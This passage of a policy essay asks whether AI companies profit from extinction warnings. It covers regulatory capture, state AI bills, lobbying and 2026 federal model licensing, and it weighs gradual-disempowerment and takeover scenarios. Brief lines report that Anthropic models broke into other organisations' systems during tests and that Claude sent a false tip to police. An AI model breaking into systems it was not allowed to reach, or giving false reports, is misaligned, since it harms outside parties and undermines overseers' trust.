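Anthropic more plausibly profits from its reputation for being careful. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk and enormous potential together are "in some ways" the company's main selling point, and that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasizing safety. This differs from the mechanism Bender and Hanna describe. A car maker that talks about crashes hopes people will buy its cars because they are safer than others, not because the danger impresses them. The pitch fails if customers stop believing that Anthropic is safer, and the company had to tell investors that four of its models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests.

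Caution can also lose customers. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay buying its products or not buy them.

Still, a reputation for caution may be worth more to Anthropic than it costs. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power the company spent on AI research in a sample week in July. In September Amodei published an essay of nearly 4,000 words calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, and ten days later Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. Amodei may have meant everything he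 wrote, since he wants the whole industry to slow down together, but his company kept selling its models that month. Anthropic told investors it believed the market would reward trustworthy AI, but admitted that the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

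## Do extinction warnings bring companies the rules they want?

A company can also profit from fear that leads to favorable laws. In the chemical plant example, the owners spread the warning about the tank because they expected it to lead to safety rules that a smaller rival could not afford to follow. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when rules made for the public come to serve the companies they govern.

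Critics have suggested that fear of extinction could help AI companies in three ways. Governments might introduce licenses that only large companies can afford. They might accept voluntary promises instead of passing laws. Or they might write rules about future machines and leave today's products unregulated. These aims partly conflict, since a company that wants licensing to keep out rivals can't also want governments to rely on voluntary promises.

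### Licensing and small rivals

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *ChatGPT chief calls for AI rules*. Technology executives rarely ask for regulation, and many people suspected that Altman wanted to keep competitors out.

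The suspicion makes economic sense. Suppose a license costs $10 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. A company with sales of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the license, while a startup with sales of $20 million would spend 50%. A rule that required developers to monitor or recall every copy of a model would effectively ban open-weight models.

In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused companies with large models of pushing governments to burden their competitors, including open ones. He did not name the companies, and he conceded that any particular person's motives are hard to guess. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how regulatory capture could happen without corruption. Legislators who know little about a new technology ask for help from people who understand it, many of whom work for the dominant companies.

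Altman's proposal would have applied to OpenAI first. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reports that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own and Microsoft. This might have stopped a startup that was catching up to them, but not a small one. Congress never created the agency he proposed. When Altman testified again in May 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". OpenAI had more competitors by then and would have gained more from a barrier than in 2023, but he had stopped asking for one.

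California was a better test because companies had to take a position on an actual bill. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow plans for preventing catastrophes. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and modified versions on which developers had spent at least $10 million. A startup that adapted a free model for $1 million would have had no duties. For a model that cost $100 million or more to train, $10 million in compliance costs would have added at most a tenth to that cost.

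Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that SB 1047 did not involve licenses either. Most large companies opposed the bill, but if they had wanted fear of catastrophe to produce rules that would hold back small rivals, they should have supported it and asked for lower thresholds. Local News Matters quotes letters from Meta, Google and a group of startup founders, and the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* covers Meta's objections in more detail.

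| Who | Position on SB 1047 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell | For | It was the bare minimum for effective regulation |
| Anthropic | Cautiously favorable after amendments | The benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| OpenAI | Against | The federal government should regulate the largest models |
| Google | Against | California would become one of the worst places to develop AI |
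| Meta | Against | The required safety tests did not exist, and open models would suffer |
| More than 130 startup founders and Y Combinator, which funds startups | Against | Vague wording could "kill California tech" |

The startups had some reason to worry. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM founded, warned that burdens on open models would limit startups' access to advanced AI and make them depend on proprietary systems. A startup below the threshold could have been hurt if Meta had stopped giving its models away. OpenAI and Google, which mainly sell access to closed models, would have gained customers in that case, but they still opposed the bill.

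Anthropic came closest to supporting the bill, but only after helping to weaken it. It first sent legislators a letter asking them to remove or change several provisions, including "broad pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state act before a model had hurt anyone. Legislators adopted many of the changes. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but that it wasn't certain. A company that hoped to burden its rivals would have had little reason to ask for weaker enforcement. Ng did suspect that one prominent supporter had a commercial interest in the bill, but through selling compliance services to AI companies rather than building models.

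Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected, among other things, that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His complaint was that the bill spared small developers, which is the opposite of what the capture theory would predict.

State laws passed since then also focus on large companies. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual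 independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law does not apply to small companies, which would be hurt most by the fixed cost of an audit.

The accusation of capture has nevertheless become more specific. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that he said were damaging startups. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 the month before. Dario Amodei replied that the law exempted companies with revenue under $500 million, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. Nothing in the laws supports Sacks's claim about startups, though he could still argue that states will lower the thresholds later.

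Anthropic may have gained an advantage over its large rivals. It had been publishing safety frameworks since 2023, so a law that required them changed little for it and made less careful competitors catch up. A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law to avoid spending more while their competitors had to match them. Even if Anthropic had this motive, the public still got the safety frameworks.

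Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts in government, universities and civil society, mostly American. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. Most of the experts worried about weak rules or none, whereas public discussion of regulatory capture had mostly been about large companies seeking strict rules. Only three of the interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors. In one, an economist said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model cost a billion dollars, since few startups could afford to compete anyway. In another, a think tank executive said that companies weren't seeking such barriers because they had not yet made AI a commercial success. That reason no longer applies, so companies may be more interested in such barriers now than in 2024.

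### Promises instead of laws

In July 2023, seven companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic made voluntary commitments to President Biden that Hanna and Bender call toothless. They promised to test their models before release, share information about risks, protect the models from theft and develop ways of marking AI-made content. They also promised research on bias and privacy, so the commitments covered more than catastrophic risks. Hanna and Bender are right that the government had no special means of punishing a company that broke its commitments.

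It is harder to show that the promises took the place of a law. Congress passed no general law on powerful AI models that year, but it had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, so it might well have passed no AI law even without the promises. Three months after the companies made them, Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. That requirement was binding until Trump rescinded the order.

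The best evidence that companies have used promises to resist laws comes from OpenAI. In its letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models and cited its own voluntary commitments as part of the existing federal effort. Congress had not passed any such regulation. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Former employees complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, then opposed it once it was drafted.

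In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Christopher Lehane, asked Governor Newsom to accept other safety commitments as compliance with state requirements. Under his proposal, a developer would comply if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Both were voluntary, and OpenAI had already agreed to work with the federal agency and announced that it would sign the code. The company could therefore have met a legal duty through agreements it had chosen to make.

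But Lehane argued for this by citing competition with China, not fear of extinction. He asked Newsom to imagine the space race if California had burdened its aerospace companies with inconsistent rules. He also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from requirements that larger companies could bear more easily, which a company trying to keep out startups would not have done. OpenAI seems to have wanted lighter rules for everyone.

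The promises eventually made legislation easier. A press release from the California State Senate describes SB 53 as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". The companies could not easily argue that measures they had already promised were impossible. But the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had worried that companies could end up setting the agenda for regulators by announcing their own safety practices. SB 53 partly confirms that worry, because developers still write the safety frameworks that the law makes them publish.

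New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies lobbied against it and got a weaker law without offering any new promises. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act close to its model, California's SB 53, and the version she signed in December capped the fine for a first violation at $1 million.

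### Steering legislators toward future machines

To protect their current products with warnings about superintelligence, companies would have to persuade legislators to spend their time on machines that don't exist yet. Wei and colleagues found some support for the general idea. Their experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers regard as the problem, in 15 of the 17 interviews, more often than lobbying and other direct advocacy (13), influence on academic research (10) or control of information (9). An AI ethics researcher said that the attention to text and image generators let police, military and surveillance uses escape notice.

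However, most of the messages these experts attributed to companies were not about extinction. Companies told policymakers that rules would help China win an arms race, that safety came at the expense of innovation, and that open models drove economic growth. They also asked governments to regulate particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose models. Under such rules, if a hospital's chatbot gave dangerous advice, the hospital would be responsible, but the company that built the model might not be. A company that wants these rules has a reason to talk about present harms, as long as someone else is liable for them.

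Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for similar arguments in the news. They read 100 articles, 25 that researchers had collected and 75 that Reuters published around the time of the British, South Korean and French AI summits. Two people read each article separately, then settled their differences. They recorded each way companies or governments appeared to be undermining regulation, and counted 249 instances of 27 methods, such as lobbying, private meetings and ignoring existing laws.

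About half of the articles contained an argument that served to justify this behavior. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of all the articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 percent, followed by appeals to the national interest and then to competitiveness, in 12 percent. None of the 11 recurring arguments that Birhane and colleagues describe is about extinction. One of the periods they covered ran from October 2023 to February 2024, when the extinction statement was still recent and the British government held a summit on catastrophic risk.

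Before discussing their answers, the study's two readers had chosen exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, so another team might have produced different counts. Birhane and colleagues were also looking mainly for arguments against regulation. They could have missed a company that used fear to get a rule it liked if a journalist reported only that the company supported regulation. But they are severe critics of the industry and had no reason to overlook an argument that made it look bad.

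Altman's behavior at the 2023 hearing is also hard to reconcile with the idea that he was steering lawmakers. Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reproduces his written testimony, which has sections on privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation and cybersecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's old statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs instead of correcting him and talking about extinction.

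OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 is the clearest case of a company steering legislators, and it steered them toward present harms and away from extinction risk. The company told Wiener to leave the dangers of the largest models to the federal government and suggested that states address deepfakes and bias in hiring instead. Newsom made the same distinction in his veto message, contrasting SB 1047 with the bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks" from AI.

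Meta made the distraction argument itself. Around the time of the British summit in November 2023, Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, played down speculative risks from future AI and said they should not crowd out more immediate problems. Crawford or Bender could have said much the same. But Meta was giving away its Llama models, and rules based on fear of catastrophe threatened open models more than almost any other product. Clegg may have believed what he said, since Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had been dismissing the danger for years. The belief was still convenient for Meta, just as critics think fear of extinction was convenient for OpenAI.

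The charge of regulatory capture can also serve the interests of those who make it. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies and investors who make the charge, citing LeCun and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among their examples. An investor who wants no rules can call any proposed rule a plot by large companies and so appear to be defending small ones.

### Lobbying and campaign money

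From 2020 to early 2025, Meta spent about $91 million lobbying the federal government, Google $58 million, Microsoft $44 million, OpenAI $2.6 million and Anthropic $1.4 million. These totals cover every subject, and the older companies lobby on many besides AI, so the totals are a poor measure of how hard each company worked on AI policy. Still, Meta spent the most and was the only one of the five whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement.

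According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them. That year, 77 percent of the registered meetings that senior members of the European Commission held about AI were with companies. Industry had the means to get the rules it wanted, so it matters which rules it asked for.

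Trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. This is a good reason to distrust a chief executive who asks Congress for rules, but it is also a reason to doubt that these companies use fear to get the rules they want. If they did, they would ask for strict rules in private too.

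Small rivals, which fear-driven rules are supposed to crush, lobby too. Two of the experts independently brought up Cédric O, a former French minister who had been critical of the technology industry. He later co-founded Mistral, a startup that develops open models, and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements of the EU's AI Act.

In August 2025 the industry turned to elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz became leading donors to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that such committees aimed to block state AI rules and punish legislators who promoted them. Amodei gave $1 million to a rival network, Public First, which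 wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has given millions to a related non-profit on condition that the money not go to elections.

Sledge counted $50.7 million in spending by the two networks in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act as a member of New York's state assembly and was running for Congress in Manhattan. A later count in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put Leading the Future's spending against him at more than $8.1 million and Public First's spending for him at about $15 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

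If OpenAI's leaders saw fear of catastrophe as a way to get helpful laws, Brockman's spending against Bores worked against that goal, because Bores had written the sort of law that such fear produces. Anthropic's donations fit the capture theory better, because they help people who want rules that Anthropic can meet more easily than some of its rivals. But they also fit the simpler explanation that Amodei thinks AI is dangerous. The donations alone can't show which explanation is right, since he would support the same candidates for either reason.

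The money bought little influence in November. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The network started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, one of the groups now suing the AI companies, told Sledge that the industry had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and products that might take their jobs "and maybe kill us all". If he is right, talk of extinction helped make the industry's spending less effective.

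### The federal government's turn in 2026

President Trump's administration had promised to leave AI companies alone, but in June 2026 it began to control which models they could release. Early that month Trump signed an order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced AI. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order did not create a compulsory license, and Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have done so without the support of a statute.

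On 12 June the Commerce Department used its power over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic returned both models to the market on 1 July.

At first it was unclear whether the government had singled out Anthropic, which had been quarrelling with the administration for months over military uses of Claude. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought it had not, because OpenAI also had to wait for approval two weeks later. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organizations that the government had vetted. Officials reportedly finished the framework in August but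 kept it secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had concluded much the same in June.

This is the closest America has come to the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023, so it ought to show which companies gain from licensing. Anthropic lost sales of its best models for almost three weeks. OpenAI may have picked up some of those customers, but it then had to hold back its own newest model. According to RANE, OpenAI accepted the vetting but didn't want it to become the long-term norm. The organizations on the approved list had the advantage of using GPT-5.6 before their competitors. RANE expects Chinese developers to benefit if the restrictions continue, because they can sell competing models abroad while American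 companies wait.

Large companies could still benefit in the long run. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in particular companies, made without clear rules. When the rules are secret, a company has to learn what officials want by talking to them, which is easier if it has a large Washington office and a chief executive who meets the president. A startup that trained a very powerful model might not know whom to call. This resembles the barrier that critics of Altman's proposal feared, and it may be worse, because under a published licensing law the startup would at least know what to do.

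Extinction warnings probably played only a small part in this. Trump's order was about cybersecurity, and the officials who acted against Fable 5 cited security fears. Models that can break into other people's computers are a danger now, whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Anthropic got a version of this, but it had not asked for what Transformer calls an "arbitrary, post-hoc system", and it was the first company to lose a model under that system.

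## Does the argument hold if the risk is real?

Most people who call extinction talk a distraction have done so in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, where they had little room to spell out their reasoning. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote the argument out as premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
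   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate the debate about AI policy and argue for regulating themselves.
   - AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
   - Political leaders draft laws about AI that does not exist yet.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from that harm.

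The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues looked for faults in the premises. They asked whether each effect happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether the effect would take attention away from present harms.

| Supposed effect | Does it happen? | Does extinction talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily; the money could also help with present harms |
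| Executives dominate | Partly: many other people signed the extinction statement | Probably not; executives already had power | It could |
| Companies talk about future risks | Little evidence | Companies seem to use other tactics | Somewhat, if they also played down present harms |
| Laws about future AI | Mostly not: California passed laws on deepfakes and rejected one on catastrophes | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

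They concluded that the argument is "largely unsupported". One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and campaigns on extinction risk, so it is worth checking whether the paper is biased toward his side.

The objections about cause hold up well. Investment rose sharply after ChatGPT, and executives in many industries have dominated debates about their own regulation. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy executives usually did so by playing down risks, so warning of extinction would be an odd way to do the same.

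Their evidence about what companies say is weaker. They cite the head of Google, who called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That shows a company responds to public embarrassment, but not what it tells legislators. They also argue that attention to present harms has held steady or grown, but it might have grown more without the talk of extinction.

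The reconstruction also makes the argument easier to refute than it should be. Its first premise requires all four effects, but one is enough to show distraction. If legislators neglected hiring software because they were thinking about superintelligence, that would be a distraction even if no investor had heard of the danger. The four effects also leave out the most direct cause of distraction, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes as using limited talent, funding and attention on existential risk. A foundation could do this without any company's help. Swoboda and colleagues reply only briefly that attention is not always zero-sum, and they concede that there could be "some" distraction.

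### What the word "distraction" assumes

Neither premise mentions how likely extinction is. A doctor who leaves a patient with a broken wrist to treat someone having a heart attack takes attention away from a real injury, but nobody would call the heart attack a distraction. They might if the second patient only had indigestion. Even if critics proved that extinction talk takes attention from present harms, they would still need a premise about how likely extinction is to show that this was a mistake.

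An invented example shows how much depends on the probability of extinction. Suppose a government can spend $100 million either on inspecting medical software, which would save 1,000 lives, or on research that would reduce the chance of extinction by one ten-thousandth of its current value. About 8 billion people are alive.

If the chance of extinction is 5 percent, the research saves, on average,

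8,000,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.0001 = 40,000 lives

If the chance is one in a million, it saves

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.0001 = 0.8 lives

The research and the inspections are worth the same when the chance of extinction is one in 800, or 0.125 percent. At 5 percent the research is worth 40 times as much as the inspections, and at one in a million it is a distraction. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts, so by this calculation both groups should fund the research.

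But the answer also depends on how well the research works. If it is a hundred times less effective, the two options are equally good only when the chance of extinction reaches 12.5 percent, and both groups should fund the inspections. So someone can believe the danger is real and still think most of the money spent on reducing it is wasted.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody has a reliable figure for this calculation. They may be right, but anyone who calls extinction talk a distraction is relying on a figure too. In this example, that person must believe that the chance is below one in 800 or that the research is nearly useless. Someone who has no idea whether the chance is above or below that has no grounds for calling the research a distraction.

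The critics have a better objection, which is that some calculations favor work on extinction risk whatever the evidence. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) repeats the common argument that even a very improbable extinction deserves a great deal of effort because so much would be lost. In the example, the inspections are the better choice at a one-in-a-million chance of extinction only because the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. If it included a quadrillion future people, the research would save 100,000 lives on average even at that chance. It is reasonable to distrust this method, because it would make research on almost any other imaginable catastrophe look just as good.

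Some harms deserve attention however likely extinction is. The Detroit police, for example, owed Robert Williams an apology and compensation for his wrongful arrest. That is a good reason to keep working on wrongful arrests, but not for other people to keep quiet about extinction.

Some critics say their view depends on how likely extinction is. In Noema in 2023, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers listed checkpoints on the way to extinction that would show when the risk "may need to be prioritized". One is a fully automated economy, because until then a superintelligence would need people to supply it with electricity and computer chips. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence might manipulate people into providing these, so it would be safer to stop before building one. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom they also quote, likewise said of an all-powerful doomsday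 computer, "don't build one". People who want a ban on superintelligence agree with him, but a government is unlikely to forbid something so profitable unless somebody persuades it of the danger.

### When a motive is evidence

Even if the motive claim is right and companies warn of extinction because they profit from doing so, whether readers can dismiss the warnings depends on what the companies would have said if there were no danger. Fuggetta explains in *Hume's Likelihood Ratios* that evidence supports a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If companies would be equally likely to give the warnings either way, the warnings should not change anyone's mind.

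Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is seriously dangerous and then hears a warning. The table uses invented figures to show how likely they should think the danger is afterwards, depending on which of three speakers gave the warning.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Probability of danger afterwards |
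|---|---|---|---|
| A company that would warn anyway | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| A researcher who loses money by warning | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| A company that tends to hide real dangers | 40% | 80% | about 5% |

For the researcher, the calculation is

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.40

If a company would warn of extinction whether or not the risk was real, its warning isn't evidence either way, and someone who put the risk at 10 percent before hearing it has no reason to change that estimate. So proof that Sam Altman talked about extinction only to impress investors would be a reason to ignore his warnings, but it wouldn't affect the other reasons for worry.

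A critic who treats a company's warning as evidence of safety has to show that the company resembles the last one in the table. There is a little evidence for this. Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers said that the company's agreements stopped employees from telling regulators about safety risks. If that is true, OpenAI may have been more willing to warn about AI in general than to let its staff describe particular dangers. But one complaint is far from enough to show that companies warn more when there is nothing to fear.

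Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction counts for more because he gave up a job at Anthropic to make it. Similarly, American courts normally exclude hearsay but can admit a statement so damaging to the person who made it that nobody would have said it without believing it. Coxon's sacrifice shows only that he was probably sincere, however, and he could still be mistaken.

Each additional warning like his also adds less evidence than the table suggests. AI companies have thousands of employees, and a few might resign in alarm even if there were no danger. If ten researchers at one company have read the same papers and talked to one another, their warnings are much weaker evidence than warnings from ten people who reached the conclusion separately.

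The same standard should apply to the critics. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con* could hardly have found the companies' warnings correct with a title like that, just as Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could not have concluded that extinction was unlikely. The position either book takes is therefore almost no evidence about extinction. Bender's defenders could fairly point out that she was a sceptic long before the book, but the same defence applies to Altman, who was talking about the end of the world years before he had a chatbot to sell.

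Admissions that go against the speaker's own position are more informative. Narayanan had made the distraction argument in public, so his later statement that he had been wrong is some evidence against it. By the same reasoning, the most persuasive part of the paper by Swoboda and colleagues is its concession that there may be some distraction, because an employee of the Future of Life Institute had no obvious reason to want that included.

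All of this matters most when a reader can't check a claim. The psychologists Hahn, Harris and Corner note in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional ways of judging an argument ignore the speaker's reliability, while probabilistic ones can account for it. But a reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing who paid the mathematician. Much of the dispute about extinction falls between these cases. Readers can examine Bostrom's reasoning, whoever repeats it, but they have to take a laboratory's word for what its unreleased models can do.

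### Catastrophes that build up slowly

So far the two concerns have been rivals. They would be much less so if present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that they could, even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. They treat today's AI as an *existential risk factor*, something that makes a catastrophe from another source more likely or makes people less able to respond to it. They describe several routes:

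- Rivalry over AI makes war between great powers more likely, including nuclear war.
- Recommendation software spreads false claims about vaccines, and people then respond badly to a pandemic.
- Governments use facial recognition and other surveillance to keep a repressive regime in power permanently.
- Companies grow rich enough to weaken the laws that are supposed to restrain them.

They cite Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* for the point about surveillance. The book contains material for a warning of existential catastrophe, though Crawford did not write it as one.

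Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their work a first step and don't estimate how large any of these effects is. Size matters because a harm can add so little to the risk of extinction that nobody should choose to work on it for that reason. False claims about vaccines, for example, made the COVID-19 pandemic worse, but the pandemic came nowhere near ending humanity. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also leave out ways AI might reduce other risks, such as by helping to design vaccines.

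Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further and suggests that smaller harms might together cause the catastrophe. She contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an *accumulative* one. In her example, set in 2040, deepfakes have made people distrust all news, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch everyone. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another go to war.

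Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out, but she argues that the modern world is far more connected and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that spread everywhere. Yet most economies were growing again within a year or two. Her scenario requires that nobody ever recover, and connection alone doesn't explain why that would happen.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer a better reason. One of them is David Krueger, who spoke on Bernie Sanders's panel. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they need people. Workers receive about 60 percent of America's national income, and their spending decides much of what companies produce. A strike works because the employer can't do without the strikers. AI could undo this in stages:

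1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and any company that refuses loses business to its rivals.
2. People have less income, so companies pay less attention to what they want.
3. Governments collect most of their taxes from AI companies and have less reason to listen to citizens.
4. The companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to reverse any of this.

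This scenario begins with job losses and corporate influence, which Bender and Hanna have criticized for years. It doesn't require anyone to build a power-seeking machine. Recovery is difficult because people have lost the means to force it.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds both scenarios implausible because people in them hardly fight back, even as every event makes their situation worse. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect economic pressure to wear it down. The 2026 American elections support Jedlička so far, since the AI industry spent heavily and gained little. But voters still had jobs and taxable incomes, and Kulveit and colleagues' theory is about what happens when they don't. Jedlička also thinks that fear of what AI will do might itself cause a major social conflict before the technology arrives.

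People who make this kind of argument can also be too quick to call something disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that depending on AI, or letting it make decisions for a while, is not disempowerment unless people have also permanently lost any realistic way to take back control. A city that lets software decide who gets welfare has given up some control, but the loss is not permanent if its council can cancel the contract next year.

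If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a union that resists automation is also working on existential risk, and it makes little sense to call either concern a distraction from the other. But this argument applies to only some present harms. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all of them have existential implications. Washington's school district was wrong to fire Sarah Wysocki over a test-score formula, but firing her did not make the collapse of civilization more likely.

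### Shared remedies and real conflicts

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly ignore each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score how 3,555 papers from the two fields dealt with the other field. It found little or no engagement in 95.4 percent of them. Only 32 papers set out to reject the other field's approach, and 59 seriously tried to combine the two. The counts are rough because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh revised some of their own judgments after reading the model's reasons. Still, open hostility seems much rarer in research than in newspapers.

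The same survey found that both fields worry about secrecy, weak regulation, and tests that don't measure what they are supposed to. An independent auditor with access to a model could look for both discrimination and deception. A law that made companies report incidents like Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would also help both groups. If a detective had believed the tip, it might have led to a wrongful arrest. People who fear losing control of AI would want to know about it too, because an AI system did something its makers had not intended.

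Swoboda and colleagues examine an argument that takes this further. On this argument, AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or short-sighted, and there are good reasons to guard against those failings anyway, so nobody needs to spend much on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers may have to study the worst cases to learn which failings matter most. Anthropic's experience supports this reply, since it took an experiment to show that repairing the misconfigured hacking tests would not have been enough.

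Other remedies conflict. People who worry about corporate power often want companies to publish their models for anyone to download, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, while people who worry about engineered viruses want sufficiently capable models kept private. A company could compromise by giving access only to approved researchers, but then it would be choosing who scrutinizes it.

Control over AI development raises a similar problem. Kasirzadeh thinks the danger of a sudden takeover calls for central control, like the rules on nuclear weapons, while slowly accumulating harms call for many separate bodies that each watch one part of society. She would combine them. But an authority strong enough to stop everyone in the world from training a superintelligence would have a great deal of power. It might reduce one existential risk while increasing another, permanent repression, which Bucknall and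 Dori-Hacohen list among the catastrophes to avoid.

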